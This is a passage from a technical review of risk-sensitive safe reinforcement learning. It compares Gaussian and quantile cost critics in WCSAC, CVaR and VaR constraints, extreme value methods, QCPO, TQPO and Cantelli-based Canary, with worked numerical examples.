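The Gaussian critic comes from Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov's *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), where they trained simulated cars to turn left across traffic and to merge onto a highway. When trained with a higher penalty for collisions, the cars often did not attempt the manoeuvre. Tang and colleagues therefore trained a critic to predict the mean and variance of future reward, and maximised the CVaR of the normal distribution with that mean and variance. At lower tail levels, the cars collided less often and took longer. Yang and colleagues apply the same method to cost.

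One network predicts the mean Q_c and another the variance V_c. The mean follows the ordinary Bellman equation, Q_c(s, a) = c + γE[Q_c(s′, a′)]. The variance has a recursion of its own:

V_c(s, a) = c² + 2γc E[Q_c(s′, a′)] + γ² E[V_c(s′, a′)] + γ² E[Q_c(s′, a′)²] − Q_c(s, a)².

The first four terms add up to the average squared cost, and the last subtracts the squared mean. Substituting the equation for Q_c(s, a) gives a shorter form:

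V_c(s, a) = γ² (E[V_c(s′, a′)] + Var[Q_c(s′, a′)]).

The variance comes from the randomness that remains after the next step and the randomness in where that step leads. In the example, the cost from each next state is fixed, so the first source contributes zero. The second contributes 0.9 × (0 − 1)² + 0.1 × (10 − 1)² = 9, so the standard deviation is 3.

To train the two networks, the algorithm measures how far the predicted distribution is from the target distribution using the 2-Wasserstein distance. This distance compares the two quantile functions at every level from 0 to 1 and takes the root of the average squared gap. For two normal distributions, its square is

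(Q₁ − Q₂)² + V₁ + V₂ − 2√(V₁V₂).

The last three terms equal (√V₁ − √V₂)², so this amounts to one squared error for the mean and another for the standard deviation.

Minimizing the second error can underestimate the standard deviation when the targets come from single transitions. The recursion averages over next states, but each record in the replay buffer contains only one. In the example, with Q_c(s, a) correctly at 1, the variance target is −1 after a harmless transition and 99 after a costly one. These average to 9, the correct variance. But the loss compares standard deviations, and −1 has no real square root, so a program has to replace it with zero or a tiny positive number. The loss is then smallest at the average of the square roots, 0.1 × √99, or about 1.0, when the true standard deviation is 3. An ordinary squared error on the variance would recover 9. The example is extreme,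 but the direction of the bias is general, because the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average.

Once the critic has a mean and a standard deviation, CVaR has a closed form:

Γ(s, a) = Q_c(s, a) + [φ(Φ⁻¹(ε))/ε] × √V_c(s, a),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of its cumulative distribution function. The factor in square brackets depends only on ε, and can be computed once before training. It is 0 at ε = 1, where CVaR is the mean, about 0.80 at ε = 0.5 and about 1.75 at ε = 0.1.

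Take a mean of 8, a standard deviation of 5 and a limit of 15, all in the same units.

- At ε = 0.1, CVaR is 8 + 1.755 × 5, or about 16.8. This is over the limit, so λ rises.
- At ε = 0.5, CVaR is 8 + 0.798 × 5, or about 12.0. This is within the limit, so λ falls.

The policy would meet the limit at ε = 0.1 if its mean cost fell to about 6.2 or its standard deviation fell to about 4.0. Reducing the standard deviation by one unit therefore brings the policy closer to the limit than reducing the mean by one unit, which pushes the actor toward predictable costs. VaR at ε = 0.1 is 14.4, so the policy would already meet the same limit on VaR.

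(Tang and colleagues print the factor as φ(ε)/Φ(ε), without the inverse. At ε = 0.1 that is about 0.74 instead of 1.75, and anyone who copied it into this example would get a CVaR of 11.7 and conclude that the policy was safe.)

### What a mean and a variance leave out

*Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues, 2019) examines which summaries of a distribution a critic can learn exactly from Bellman updates. These include the mean alone and the mean and variance together. The Gaussian critic could therefore, in principle, learn its mean and variance exactly, sampling problems aside. Its weakness is that it estimates the tail from them by assuming the distribution is Gaussian.

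The Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of 16.8 at ε = 0.1 for any cost distribution with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 5, but the true CVaR depends on the distribution's shape. If the cost is 6.33 in 90 per cent of episodes and 23 in the other 10 per cent, the CVaR is 23, the highest possible for this mean and standard deviation. Cantelli's inequality gives the matching bound for probabilities. If the cost is 3 or 13 with equal probability, the CVaR is 13, so the formula overestimates it. The normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation also puts about 5 per cent of its probability on negative costs, which cannot occur in tasks that count unsafe steps.

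Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation can underestimate the tail. However, it is simple, adds only one output to SAC-Lagrangian's critic, and needs no sampling to compute CVaR. It is also reasonable in some tasks, because the sum of many small independent costs is roughly normal. In tasks with hazards, the costs tend to be distributed differently: many episodes have a cost at or near zero, and a few have a high cost because the robot gets stuck.

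### The quantile critic

The other version of WCSAC makes no assumption about the shape of the cost distribution. The quantile function F⁻¹(τ) gives the cost that a fraction τ of outcomes does not exceed. VaR_ε is F⁻¹(1 − ε), and CVaR_ε is the average of F⁻¹(τ) over all τ from 1 − ε to 1.

Quantile regression learns this function from samples by minimizing a loss that equals τ|δ| when the prediction is too low and (1 − τ)|δ| when it is too high, where δ is the target minus the prediction. At τ = 0.9, the loss for predicting too low is nine times the loss for predicting too high by the same amount. The average loss is therefore smallest when a tenth of the targets lie above the prediction, which makes the prediction the 0.9 quantile.

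*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) used this loss to learn a fixed set of quantiles, one per network output. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues made τ an input instead. Their implicit quantile network turns τ into a vector, multiplies it element by element with the state's features, and outputs the quantile at that τ. One network can then estimate the quantile at any τ, and its accuracy depends on its size and training rather than on a fixed number of outputs. Dabney and colleagues built it to play Atari games from a single reward signal. Yang and colleagues train the same kind of network on cost and use it with continuous actions.

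For each recorded transition, the algorithm draws N fractions τᵢ to train and N′ fractions τ′ⱼ to build targets, all uniformly from 0 to 1. It samples a′ from the current policy and computes every pairwise error:

δᵢⱼ = c + γ C_{τ′ⱼ}(s′, a′) − C_{τᵢ}(s, a).

Here C_τ is the network's prediction of the quantile at τ. The loss sums a penalty ρ over all pairs and divides by N′. The penalty is the quantile Huber loss,

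ρ(δ) = |τ − 1{δ < 0}| × L_κ(δ)/κ,

where 1{δ < 0} is 1 if δ is negative and 0 otherwise. L_κ(δ) is δ²/2 when |δ| is at most κ, and κ(|δ| − κ/2) beyond that.

Suppose the predicted 0.9 quantile is 4, the immediate cost is 1, γ is 0.99 and κ is 1. If the quantile drawn for the next state is 6, the target is 6.94, δ is 2.94, and the penalty is 0.9 × 2.44, or about 2.2. If the quantile drawn is 1, the target is 1.99, δ is −2.01, and the penalty is 0.1 × 1.51, or about 0.15. The first draw therefore raises the prediction much more than the second lowers it.

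To estimate CVaR, the algorithm draws K new fractions between 1 − ε and 1 and averages the network's outputs at those fractions. With ε = 0.1 and K = 3, it might draw 0.92, 0.95 and 0.99. If the network had learned a normal distribution with mean 8 and standard deviation 5, the outputs would be 15.0, 16.2 and 19.6, which average 17.0, close to the exact 16.8. The critic still trains on fractions from 0 to 1, because the targets for the upper quantiles at one state depend on all the quantiles at the next. At ε = 0.1, only about a tenth of the training fractions fall in the tail used to compute Γ.

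This flexibility has a drawback that the Gaussian critic avoids. Rowland and colleagues prove that no finite set of quantiles can be learned exactly through Bellman updates, because the quantiles of the next state's distribution do not determine those of the current one. For K fixed quantiles, they bound the average error by 2R(5 − 2γ)/((1 − γ)²K), where R is the largest reward or cost per step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is about 60,000/K. The discounted limit in Yang and colleagues' main tasks is about 2.5, so the bound is too loose to be useful at realistic values of K. Rowland and colleagues add that the learned distributions are often accurate in practice. However, the average error can be small even when the top few quantiles are inaccurate, and Keswani and colleagues, who use the same kind of cost critic, derive a bound on the CVaR error that grows as 1/√ε.

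### The bias from the Huber loss

The plain quantile loss has the same slope however close the prediction is to its target, so updates do not shrink as the error does. The Huber version fixes this by using a squared penalty for errors smaller than κ in magnitude. But minimising an asymmetric squared error gives an expectile, which generalises the mean roughly as a quantile generalises the median. With κ above zero, the critic therefore learns something between a quantile and an expectile.

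For example, if the cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and κ = 1, no error can exceed κ, so the loss is quadratic for every error. The loss for the 0.9 quantile is then smallest at 0.75, although the true quantile is 0.9. Averaging these minimisers over the top tenth of quantile levels gives a CVaR of about 0.83, while the true value is 0.95. This bias is dangerous because it understates the risk of high costs.

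Yang and colleagues use κ = 1 in their three robot tasks. The discounted cost limit is about 2.5 in two of them, so many errors will fall in the squared part of the loss. A κ of 1 would hardly matter if costs ranged over hundreds. Yang and colleagues recognise the bias, note that it is worse for larger κ, and leave its size in risk-averse training to future work.

Repeated updates can make the estimate worse because the algorithm treats the learned values at the next state as samples of cost, when they are statistics of the cost distribution. Rowland and colleagues show that with pure expectiles this mistake shrinks the learned distribution at every step back from the outcome, until it collapses to a point. They correct it with imputation, which finds a set of sample costs whose statistics match the learned values and builds the target from those samples. On a chain of 15 states, imputation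 greatly reduced the error for Huber quantiles as well. It requires solving a small optimisation problem at every update.

Other work changes the loss or the network. *A Robust Quantile Huber Loss With Interpretable Parameter Adjustment* (Malekzadeh, Plataniotis et al., 2024) notes that users often pick the threshold by rule of thumb, and derives a related loss whose parameter follows from the estimated noise in the predictions and targets. Nothing in the basic loss prevents quantile curves from crossing, so a predicted 0.95 quantile can fall below the 0.9 quantile. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) describes variants that prevent this, as well as a newer network that learns quantiles and expectiles together and whose estimate provably converges to the true distribution as the number of both goes to infinity.

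### The SpyGame experiments

Yang and colleagues designed a toy problem to compare the two critics on costs of known shape. An agency sends a spy on a series of missions. On each one the spy chooses a number a between 0 and 1, from cautious to bold, gains some information (the reward) and leaves some traces (the cost):

- reward: uniform between −0.25 + a and 0.75 + a + 0.5a²
- cost: uniform between 0.5a and 1.5a

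In the one-peaked version, every spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is a sum of many independent amounts and is close to normal. With a cost limit of 25, a spy who used the same a on every mission could set a as high as 0.25 if the limit applied to the mean, and about 0.238 if it applied to CVaR at ε = 0.1. The two values are close because the random parts of the cost mostly cancel out.

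The version of the game with a two-peaked cost distribution has a cost limit of 15 and ends after five missions unless the average reward so far exceeds 0.15. Spies who retire early leave few traces, so their costs form a second peak near zero.

Each algorithm used networks with two layers of 16 units and trained for 30,000 steps. Yang and colleagues then ran each final policy for 10,000 episodes, which was enough to measure the worst tenth of them directly.

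| Critic | One peak, limit 25 | Two peaks, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Within the limit at every ε; more over-cautious than the quantile critic at low ε | Within the limit for ε from 0.7 to 1; further over it as ε falls |
| Quantile | Within the limit at every ε; closer to it at ε = 0.1 | Within the limit at every ε; further below it as ε falls |

At ε = 1, where only the mean matters, the two critics gave almost the same results in both versions, as expected. At low ε, both varied more between the five training runs and earned less reward. Yang and colleagues suggest that quantile regression approximates the higher moments of a distribution less well than the mean, which would explain the growing caution. Whatever the cause, the caution suggests that the Huber bias did not dominate in this task, because that bias leads to too little caution in the example above.

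The design of the game casts doubt on Yang and colleagues' view that the Gaussian critic failed because of the shape of the distribution, though that explanation is plausible in general. Even a spy who always chooses a = 0 passes a single check after five missions with probability 0.775, so at most 22.5 per cent retire. If those who retire leave almost no traces and the others all end with the same cost H, the mean is 0.775H and the standard deviation is 0.418H. The Gaussian formula at ε = 0.1 then gives 1.5H, although the true CVaR is H. A Gaussian critic with the correct mean and variance should therefore have been too cautious. Either the learned policies produced quite different distributions, or the critic's mean or variance was too low. Training on the square roots of single-sample targets would lower the variance estimate.

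The experiment shows that the quantile critic can hold a limit that the Gaussian one breaks, but it is a small test, with one action dimension and short training. The Gaussian critic also failed in harder robot navigation tasks. The quantile critic did better in those tasks, but it does not guarantee that the limit holds there either. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, put a critic with 32 quantiles into soft actor-critic and trained it on the navigation task PointGoal1, with a limit of 25. They strengthened the penalty until the reward was close to zero, and the worst tenth of test episodes still had an average cost above about 130. They say the result does not isolate a cause. They also point out that cost is discounted in training but not in testing, and even a perfect critic would not remove that mismatch.

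### Gaussian tails far from the mean

The error from approximating the tail with a normal distribution depends on the distance from the mean. Tangri and Calliess measured how far the cost limit lay from the mean cost for policies trained with their own on-policy algorithm, which uses fresh episodes from the current policy for each update. The typical limit was 6.1 standard deviations above the mean in a task where a simulated four-legged robot had to run on a limited battery, and 5.0 above it in a task where a robot had to reach targets among hazards.

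On average over the second half of training, 0.2 per cent of episodes in the first task and 1.1 per cent in the second exceeded the limit. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the costs puts the probability of a breach at around one in a billion for the first task and one in ten million for the second. The observed rates were about two million and 30,000 times higher, respectively.

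These factors don't transfer directly to WCSAC, which Tangri and Calliess left out of their comparison because it learns off-policy. They concern probabilities five or six standard deviations from the mean, where the normal density falls very fast. WCSAC's experiments use tail levels between 0.1 and 1, where the largest possible error in the Gaussian formula is much smaller. In the example with a mean of 8, the largest possible shortfall at ε = 0.1 was 6.2, or 27 per cent of the true CVaR. The measurement is a good reason against using a Gaussian critic for very strict tail levels or converting its output into a probability of disaster.

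### Extreme value theory

At strict tail levels a quantile critic is also in difficulty, because it has seen so few bad outcomes. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with this. Its main tool here, called peaks over threshold, starts with a high threshold u and looks only at the excesses, the amounts by which costs above u exceed it. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses approach one family as u rises, the generalised Pareto distribution:

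P(C − u ≤ x | C > u) ≈ 1 − (1 + ξx/b)^(−1/ξ).

The scale b sets the spread of the excesses, and the shape ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out. A negative ξ gives a tail with an upper limit, a ξ near zero gives an exponential tail, and a positive ξ gives a heavier one. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), which applies the method to policy learning, notes that ξ must be below 1 for the tail to have a finite mean.

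Consider 200 episodes, of which 20 cost more than 15, and a tail level of 0.01. A direct estimate of CVaR would be the average of the two worst episodes. The alternative is to fit the distribution to all 20 excesses and extrapolate. If the fit gives ξ = 0.2 and b = 4, then

VaR = 15 + (4/0.2) × ((0.01/0.1)^(−0.2) − 1) ≈ 26.7,

and the corresponding CVaR is 26.7 + (4 + 0.2 × 11.7)/(1 − 0.2), or about 34.6. The estimate uses ten times as many episodes, and in return it relies on the assumption that the excesses really follow this family.

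*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* points out that a low threshold leaves more data but makes the approximation poorer, and that choosing the threshold by hand is impractical because the distribution changes whenever the policy does.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm on this idea. It is on-policy and does not extend soft actor-critic. After each round of episodes it sets the threshold at the mean cost, fits the generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses by maximum likelihood, and requires that

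mean cost + chosen quantile of the excesses ≤ d.

This limits a quantile, so it is closer to VaR than to CVaR. The algorithm also replays transitions more often when their rewards or costs are extreme.

Gao and colleagues prove that their quantile estimate has a lower variance than quantile regression, but the proof relies on assumptions that favour their estimate. It assumes that both methods have the same number of samples, although only some episodes exceed the threshold, and that the threshold is known exactly. With the threshold at the median and ε = 0.1, the formulas imply a 56 per cent reduction in variance. If both methods start from the same set of episodes, the reduction falls to 11 per cent, or about 1 per cent at ε = 0.01. The practical benefit must therefore come from the assumed shape of the tail, which the theorem does not use.

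To get more data for the fit, the algorithm reuses costs from earlier policies. It multiplies each cost by the ratio of the current policy's probability of taking the recorded action to the earlier policy's probability. This preserves the average cost but not the tail of the distribution, because it changes the costs themselves. For example, a cost of 20 with a ratio of 1.5 becomes a cost of 30, which may never have occurred. Gao and colleagues find that the fitted distribution varies less when samples are reused, but it could still be biased.

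The experimental results are nevertheless good. Gao and colleagues tested four navigation and four speed-limit tasks with a cost limit of 25, ten million steps and six random seeds. In tasks where their algorithm started above the limit, it quickly reached the limit and then stayed within it. Constrained policy optimisation, a standard method that limits mean cost, achieved comparable reward but exceeded the limit on PointGoal1. The generalised Pareto distribution fitted the recorded costs better than a normal distribution did. Ten samples per fit were enough in one navigation task, but PointGoal1 needed more than 20. Fitting took under ten seconds in a training run of about 12 hours.

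It is hard to say how much of this is due to the tail model. Replacing it with a constant quantile limit kept the policy safe but lowered the reward, which is some evidence that the tail model helps. But the learning curves plot average cost, so they don't show how bad the worst episodes were. A mean is also a low threshold for a theory about extremes. Gao and colleagues concede that the fit can be poor when extreme costs are not much larger than ordinary ones.

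The comparison with WCSAC is weaker still, since the two algorithms differ in much more than how they estimate the tail. WCSAC's results also vary between papers. Gao and colleagues report that it clearly broke the limit in the speed-limit task for the simulated runner HalfCheetah, but Keswani and colleagues recorded a cost of zero for it on the same task with the same limit.

*SteinGate* (2026) bounds tail risk using the distance between the policy's whole cost distribution and a reference distribution that the designer accepts as safe. It avoids estimating the tail directly because, it argues, such estimates are noisy and make training swing between excessive caution and catastrophic failure. This moves the difficulty to choosing a reference whose own tail is acceptable.

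## Can the limit be placed on VaR itself?

The limit can be placed on VaR itself, and VaR is the more natural measure for a designer who only wants to cap the probability of a breach, since a CVaR limit is stricter than necessary. But training is harder with VaR because it gives a learning algorithm less information than CVaR does. Most algorithms that constrain VaR directly are on-policy and do not build on soft actor-critic.

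### The limit as a probability

The limit VaR_ε(C) ≤ d is equivalent to P(C > d) ≤ ε. VaR is the smallest η for which P(C > η) ≤ ε, so if d satisfies this condition, VaR is at most d. Conversely, if VaR is at most d, any episode whose cost exceeds d also has a cost above VaR, which happens with probability at most ε.

Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call P(C > d) the outage probability, a term from telecommunications. In their view, the choice between CVaR and the quantile depends on what the user needs. An insurer setting a premium needs CVaR because it has to know how large the bad losses are, while a company that must guarantee an accident rate for a self-driving car needs the quantile.

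Control engineers often use a stricter kind of chance constraint. *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) requires the system to stay inside a safe region at every step of the horizon with probability at least 1 − δ. If each step outside the region has a cost of 1, this is a VaR limit with d = 0 and ε = δ. With a larger d, the agent may leave the region for a while, as long as the total cost stays within the limit.

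When d is above zero, the best action can depend on the cost so far. An agent that has taken 24 of its 25 permitted unsafe steps should take the detour, while one that has taken none can risk the shortcut. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) therefore lets the policy depend on parameters of the trajectory as well as the current state. The best policy for CVaR generally depends on history too, so this dependence isn't a reason to prefer either measure.

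### Why VaR is harder to train on

The most direct method is to replace the cost return with an indicator that equals 1 if C > d and 0 otherwise. Its mean is the breach probability, so any algorithm that limits a mean can in principle enforce the limit. But the indicator provides very little information about most episodes. If the breach probability is 0.02, a batch of 100 episodes contains two breaches on average, and 13 per cent of such batches contain none. An episode with a cost of 24.9 against a limit of 25 counts the same as one with a cost of zero.

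Chow and colleagues proved that their actor-critic algorithm for this constraint converges to a locally optimal policy under certain assumptions. The algorithm updates the policy and the multiplier only after an episode ends. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020) calls the gradient of the safe probability a key difficulty and uses a substitute for that gradient. Its algorithm drops the weight on safety to zero as soon as the constraint holds.

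The alternative is to differentiate the quantile itself. Write F for the cumulative distribution function of C, f_C for its density, θ for the policy's weights and q for VaR. Since F(q) = 1 − ε for every θ when C is continuous, differentiating both sides gives

∇q = −∇F(q) / f_C(q), with ∇F taken at fixed q.

The density in the denominator is hard to estimate and can be very small. Lowering the breach probability by 0.01 lowers VaR by about 0.1 if the density at the quantile is 0.1, but by about 10 if the density is 0.001. When costs are whole numbers, the density does not exist. In the two-step task from the first section, VaR at ε = 0.1 stays at 1 until the probability of the second move passes 0.1, then jumps to 2, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump.

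VaR does not account for the size of a breach, which also affects what the agent learns. Once an episode's accumulated cost exceeds d, further harm in that episode does not change the breach probability. If the policy's input includes the accumulated cost, the limit therefore gives the agent no incentive to avoid hazards for the rest of that episode.

### A VaR limit in soft actor-critic

The change to WCSAC would be small. Instead of averaging the quantile critic's predictions C_τ over the tail, the algorithm would read the critic once, at τ = 1 − ε:

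actor: E[α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a) + λ C_{1−ε}(s, a)]

multiplier: E[λ(d − C_{1−ε}(s, a))]

The gradient with respect to the action would pass through the critic network, so the method would not need a separate density estimate. It might still train badly. If an action has a 9 per cent chance of a disaster and otherwise no cost, the 0.9 quantile of its cost is zero. At ε = 0.1, the constraint would not steer the actor away from this action, even with an accurate critic, while the CVaR version would penalise it heavily.

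Averaging over a batch already weakens the CVaR limit, and it could weaken a VaR limit more. Suppose d = 15 and the policy chooses each of two actions half the time. The first has a cost of 30 with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise, and the second always has a cost of 20. Their VaRs at ε = 0.1 are 0 and 20, which average 10, so the multiplier falls even though 55 per cent of episodes exceed the limit. Their CVaRs are 30 and 20, which average 25, so the multiplier rises under a CVaR limit.

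No published soft actor-critic seems to use its critic this way. Keswani and colleagues learn the whole quantile function of cost but use it for CVaR. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) lists several earlier methods that limit CVaR and just one, by Thananjeyan and colleagues, that limits the probability of exceeding a given cumulative cost.

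One soft actor-critic variant does address the VaR limit, by a different route. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add the cost so far to the state and subtract a penalty from the reward of every episode that exceeds d. The penalty is λ times the episode's total cost. They prove that the best policy under this penalised reward satisfies P(C > d) ≤ ε if

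λ ≥ (best return without a limit − best return with no breaches) / (εd).

For example, let the two returns be 30 and 10, with d = 25 and ε = 0.1. The formula gives λ ≥ 8, so a breach incurs a penalty of more than 8 × 25 = 200. The policy that never breaches incurs no penalty and scores 10, so the highest-scoring policy scores at least 10. Since no policy has a return above 30, that policy's expected penalty is at most 20, and its breach probability is at most 20/200 = 0.1.

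This argument needs no quantile or density, but it requires an exact optimum and a policy that never breaches, and it leaves out the entropy bonus. The penalty is also large, nearly seven times the best possible return in the example. Jiang and colleagues prove that when the penalty does not depend on the size of the breach, the solution is the best policy under a chance constraint at some ε. But that ε depends on λ, so the designer has to search for the right λ. The formulas also divide the penalty at step t by γᵗ to cancel the discounting of rewards. At γ = 0.99 and step 1,000, this multiplies the penalty by about 23,000, which would be hard for a critic to learn.

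The better-developed VaR methods are on-policy, probably because they need complete episodes from the current policy to estimate how changing the policy affects the distribution of total cost. A replay buffer mostly holds steps taken by older policies.

### Turning the quantile into a sum of costs

Jung and colleagues' algorithm, Quantile Constrained Policy Optimization (QCPO), extends PPO. Its objective is the expected return minus λ(q − d), where q is the (1 − ε)-quantile of the cost. The standard policy gradient requires an objective that is an expected sum of per-step terms, as the expected return is. A quantile doesn't have this form, because the quantile at one state is not the average of the quantiles at the possible next states.

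It is approximately a weighted average, however. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, at no immediate cost and without discounting. From the first state the future cost is uniform between 0 and 20, and from the second it is uniform between 0 and 100. The medians are 10 and 50, which average 30, but the true median before the step is 16.7. Jung and colleagues weight each next state by the probability density of its future cost at the current quantile. The densities here are 0.05 and 0.01, with an average of 0.03, so the weights are 5/3 and 1/3. The weighted average is

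(5/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 50)/2 = 16.7.

The algorithm uses these weights to compute an additional cost for each step, so that the expected sum of the actual and additional costs approximates the quantile. With weight w, immediate cost c and quantile q(s′) at the next state, the additional cost is (w − 1)(c + γq(s′)). This cost depends on the policy, so each update computes it for the previous policy and relies on the new policy being close to the previous one.

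The weights require a density, which QCPO gets by fitting a curve to the tail. A network predicts a fixed set of quantiles, and two further networks fit a Weibull distribution to the highest of them:

P(C > x) ≈ exp(−(x/b)ᵏ).

This form comes from the large deviation principle, which describes how fast the probability of an extreme average falls as the number of terms grows. The rate depends on the process and is hard to derive, so QCPO learns b and k for each state. The Weibull distribution can fit a Gaussian tail, whose exponent is quadratic in x, as well as slower declines, such as the exponential one at k = 1.

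The theory behind the method relies on restrictive assumptions. Transitions must be deterministic, and the distribution function must be smooth and strictly increasing, a condition that rules out tasks where many episodes have a cost of exactly zero. The error bound can also be large because it contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ). If the assumed smoothness constant is 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the first part of the bound is already 11 times R, the constant that limits how much the quantile can change in one step.

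The experiments are more encouraging. Jung and colleagues trained robots on three navigation tasks with ten random seeds, a cost limit of 15 and tail levels of 0.1 and 0.2. PPO with a limit on mean cost exceeded the cost limit in about 35 per cent of episodes. QCPO kept the breach rate close to the chosen tail level in all three tasks, while the Gaussian version of WCSAC did so only in the simplest one. In that task, QCPO earned more reward than WCSAC because it used more of its allowance.

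In the other two tasks WCSAC missed the VaR limit, so it must also have missed the stricter CVaR limit it was trained on. Jung and colleagues attribute this to the Gaussian tail, which is plausible. But the algorithms also differ in how they collect data and update the policy, so the comparison does not show that constraining VaR is easier than constraining CVaR.

### Estimating the quantile's gradient from samples

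Li, Ruan and Geng (2024), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, get rid of both the additional cost and the fitted tail. Their algorithm, Tilted Quantile Policy Optimization (TQPO), is also based on PPO. It starts from the formula ∇q = −∇F(q)/f_C(q) and drops the density. A density is positive, so this changes the length of the gradient but not its direction, and the multiplier can partly compensate for the length. The rest can be estimated from samples:

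−∇F(q) = E[1{C > q} Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)].

In effect, the algorithm subtracts λ from the advantage of actions that precede a cost above q, making those actions less likely. The published equations reverse the inequality, which would penalise low-cost outcomes instead. The estimate of q moves part of the way towards the empirical quantile of each new batch.

This gradient uses q as its threshold instead of d, so about a fraction ε of each batch lies above the threshold, no matter how rare breaches of d become. The signal is therefore steadier than the breach indicator, but it still comes from few samples when ε is small.

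The tilt concerns the multiplier. The usual update adds η(q − d) to λ, where η is the step size. With d = 15, an unsafe policy early in training might have q = 100, which raises λ by 85η. Even a perfectly safe policy, with q = 0, lowers it by only 15η. The multiplier therefore overshoots and takes a long time to come down, and meanwhile the policy is too cautious. TQPO uses two step sizes:

η₊ = (G + δ)/(1 + δ) if q ≥ d, and η₋ = (1 − G + δ)/(1 + δ) if q < d.

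G is the estimated probability that the quantile lies at or below d, and δ is a small constant. If δ = 0.1 and every estimate so far has been above d, η₊ is 0.09 and η₋ is 1. The rise in the example shrinks to about 7.7, and the largest possible fall is 15. As more estimates fall below d, the two step sizes move closer together, and eventually η₊ becomes larger than η₋. The tilt weakens the response early in training, when the policy is least safe.

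Li and colleagues compared TQPO with QCPO on versions of the same three tasks, using five seeds. They also tested TQPO without the tilt and with fixed step sizes of 0.2 up and 0.8 down. The results below are for two of the tasks, with a limit of 15 and a target of 95 per cent safe episodes.

| Algorithm | SimpleEnv: return | SimpleEnv: safe episodes | DynamicEnv: return | DynamicEnv: safe episodes |
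|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCPO | 2.1 | 97% | 3.5 | 97% |
| TQPO without tilt | 10.3 | 96% | 5.3 | 95% |
| TQPO with fixed tilt | 13.9 | 92% | 11.9 | 92% |
| TQPO | 14.2 | 95% | 12.5 | 94% |

Most of TQPO's gain over QCPO came from the new gradient in SimpleEnv and from the tilt in DynamicEnv. Adding the tilt to QCPO lowered its safe share from 97 to 95 per cent in both tasks. So an overshooting multiplier explains at least part of QCPO's caution, which Li and colleagues attribute mainly to a biased estimate of the quantile. In GremlinEnv, the hardest task, where obstacles move, neither algorithm reached a safe share of 95 per cent. TQPO reached 93 and QCPO 94, and both had negative returns.

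Li and colleagues also prove that their updates converge to the optimal solution, but the proof assumes that the objective is strictly concave in the policy's weights, which doesn't hold for neural networks.

### Bounding the breach probability with the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess avoid estimating the quantile altogether. Their algorithm, Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the upper tail of any distribution with mean μ and variance σ². For any t > 0,

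P(C − μ ≥ t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²).

Assume that μ < d and set t = d − μ. The left-hand side is then P(C ≥ d), which is at least P(C > d). The breach probability is therefore at most ε whenever

σ²/(σ² + (d − μ)²) ≤ ε.

Multiplying out gives σ² ≤ εσ² + ε(d − μ)². Collecting the variance terms and dividing by ε gives the limit that Canary enforces:

(1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (d − μ)², with μ ≤ d.

The condition on the mean is necessary because a policy whose mean cost is far above d would otherwise satisfy the squared constraint. If μ = d exactly, the variance must be zero, so every episode's cost is exactly d and none exceeds it.

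If a policy's costs have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 5, and ε = 0.1, the left-hand side is 9 × 25 = 225. With d = 25 the right-hand side is 17² = 289, so the policy passes, and the inequality guarantees a breach probability of at most 25/314, or 8 per cent. With d = 15 the right-hand side is 49, so the policy fails. If the costs were normally distributed, however, the breach probability would be 8.1 per cent, which is within the 10 per cent allowed.

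Taking square roots turns the limit into μ + σ√(1/ε − 1) ≤ d, which makes it easy to compare with the Gaussian formulas. For the same mean and standard deviation, the smallest cost limit that the policy can meet is:

| Tail level | Gaussian VaR | Gaussian CVaR | Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.4 | 16.8 | 23 |
| 0.02 | 18.3 | 20.1 | 43 |

The Cantelli value is the highest CVaR that any distribution with this mean and variance can have. A policy that meets the Cantelli limit therefore also meets the CVaR limit, and so the VaR limit. The Cantelli limit also depends on the size of disasters. The policy from the first section, with three disasters of 200 in 100 episodes, has a VaR of 20 at ε = 0.05 and so meets a VaR limit of 25. Its standard deviation is about 33, and it meets the Cantelli limit only if d is at least 157.

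WCSAC's Gaussian critic already predicts a mean and a variance, so WCSAC could impose the Cantelli limit by changing one constant, from 1.755 to 3 at ε = 0.1. The guarantee would then hold for a distribution of any shape, provided both predictions were correct. Tangri and Calliess did not test this.

Canary is an on-policy extension of constrained policy optimisation (CPO). To use the standard policy gradient, the squared cost return has to be expressed as a sum over steps. Without discounting, a step with cost c adds c² + 2yc, where y is the total cost of the earlier steps. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the first adds 1, the second 3 and the third 5, for a total of 9 = 3². Each unsafe step in an episode adds more than the one before. The state has to include y, and also the current discount weight if there is discounting.

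Each update maximizes reward within a trust region, which limits how far the policy may move in one step. If no policy in the region appears to meet the Cantelli limit, the update reduces the violation instead. If none appears to keep even the mean cost within the limit, the update reduces the mean first. Tangri and Calliess bound how far one normal update can overshoot the limit, but the bound grows as 1/(1 − γ_c)², where γ_c is the discount factor for cost. Their experiments use γ_c = 1, which makes the bound infinite.

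### How noisy the estimates are

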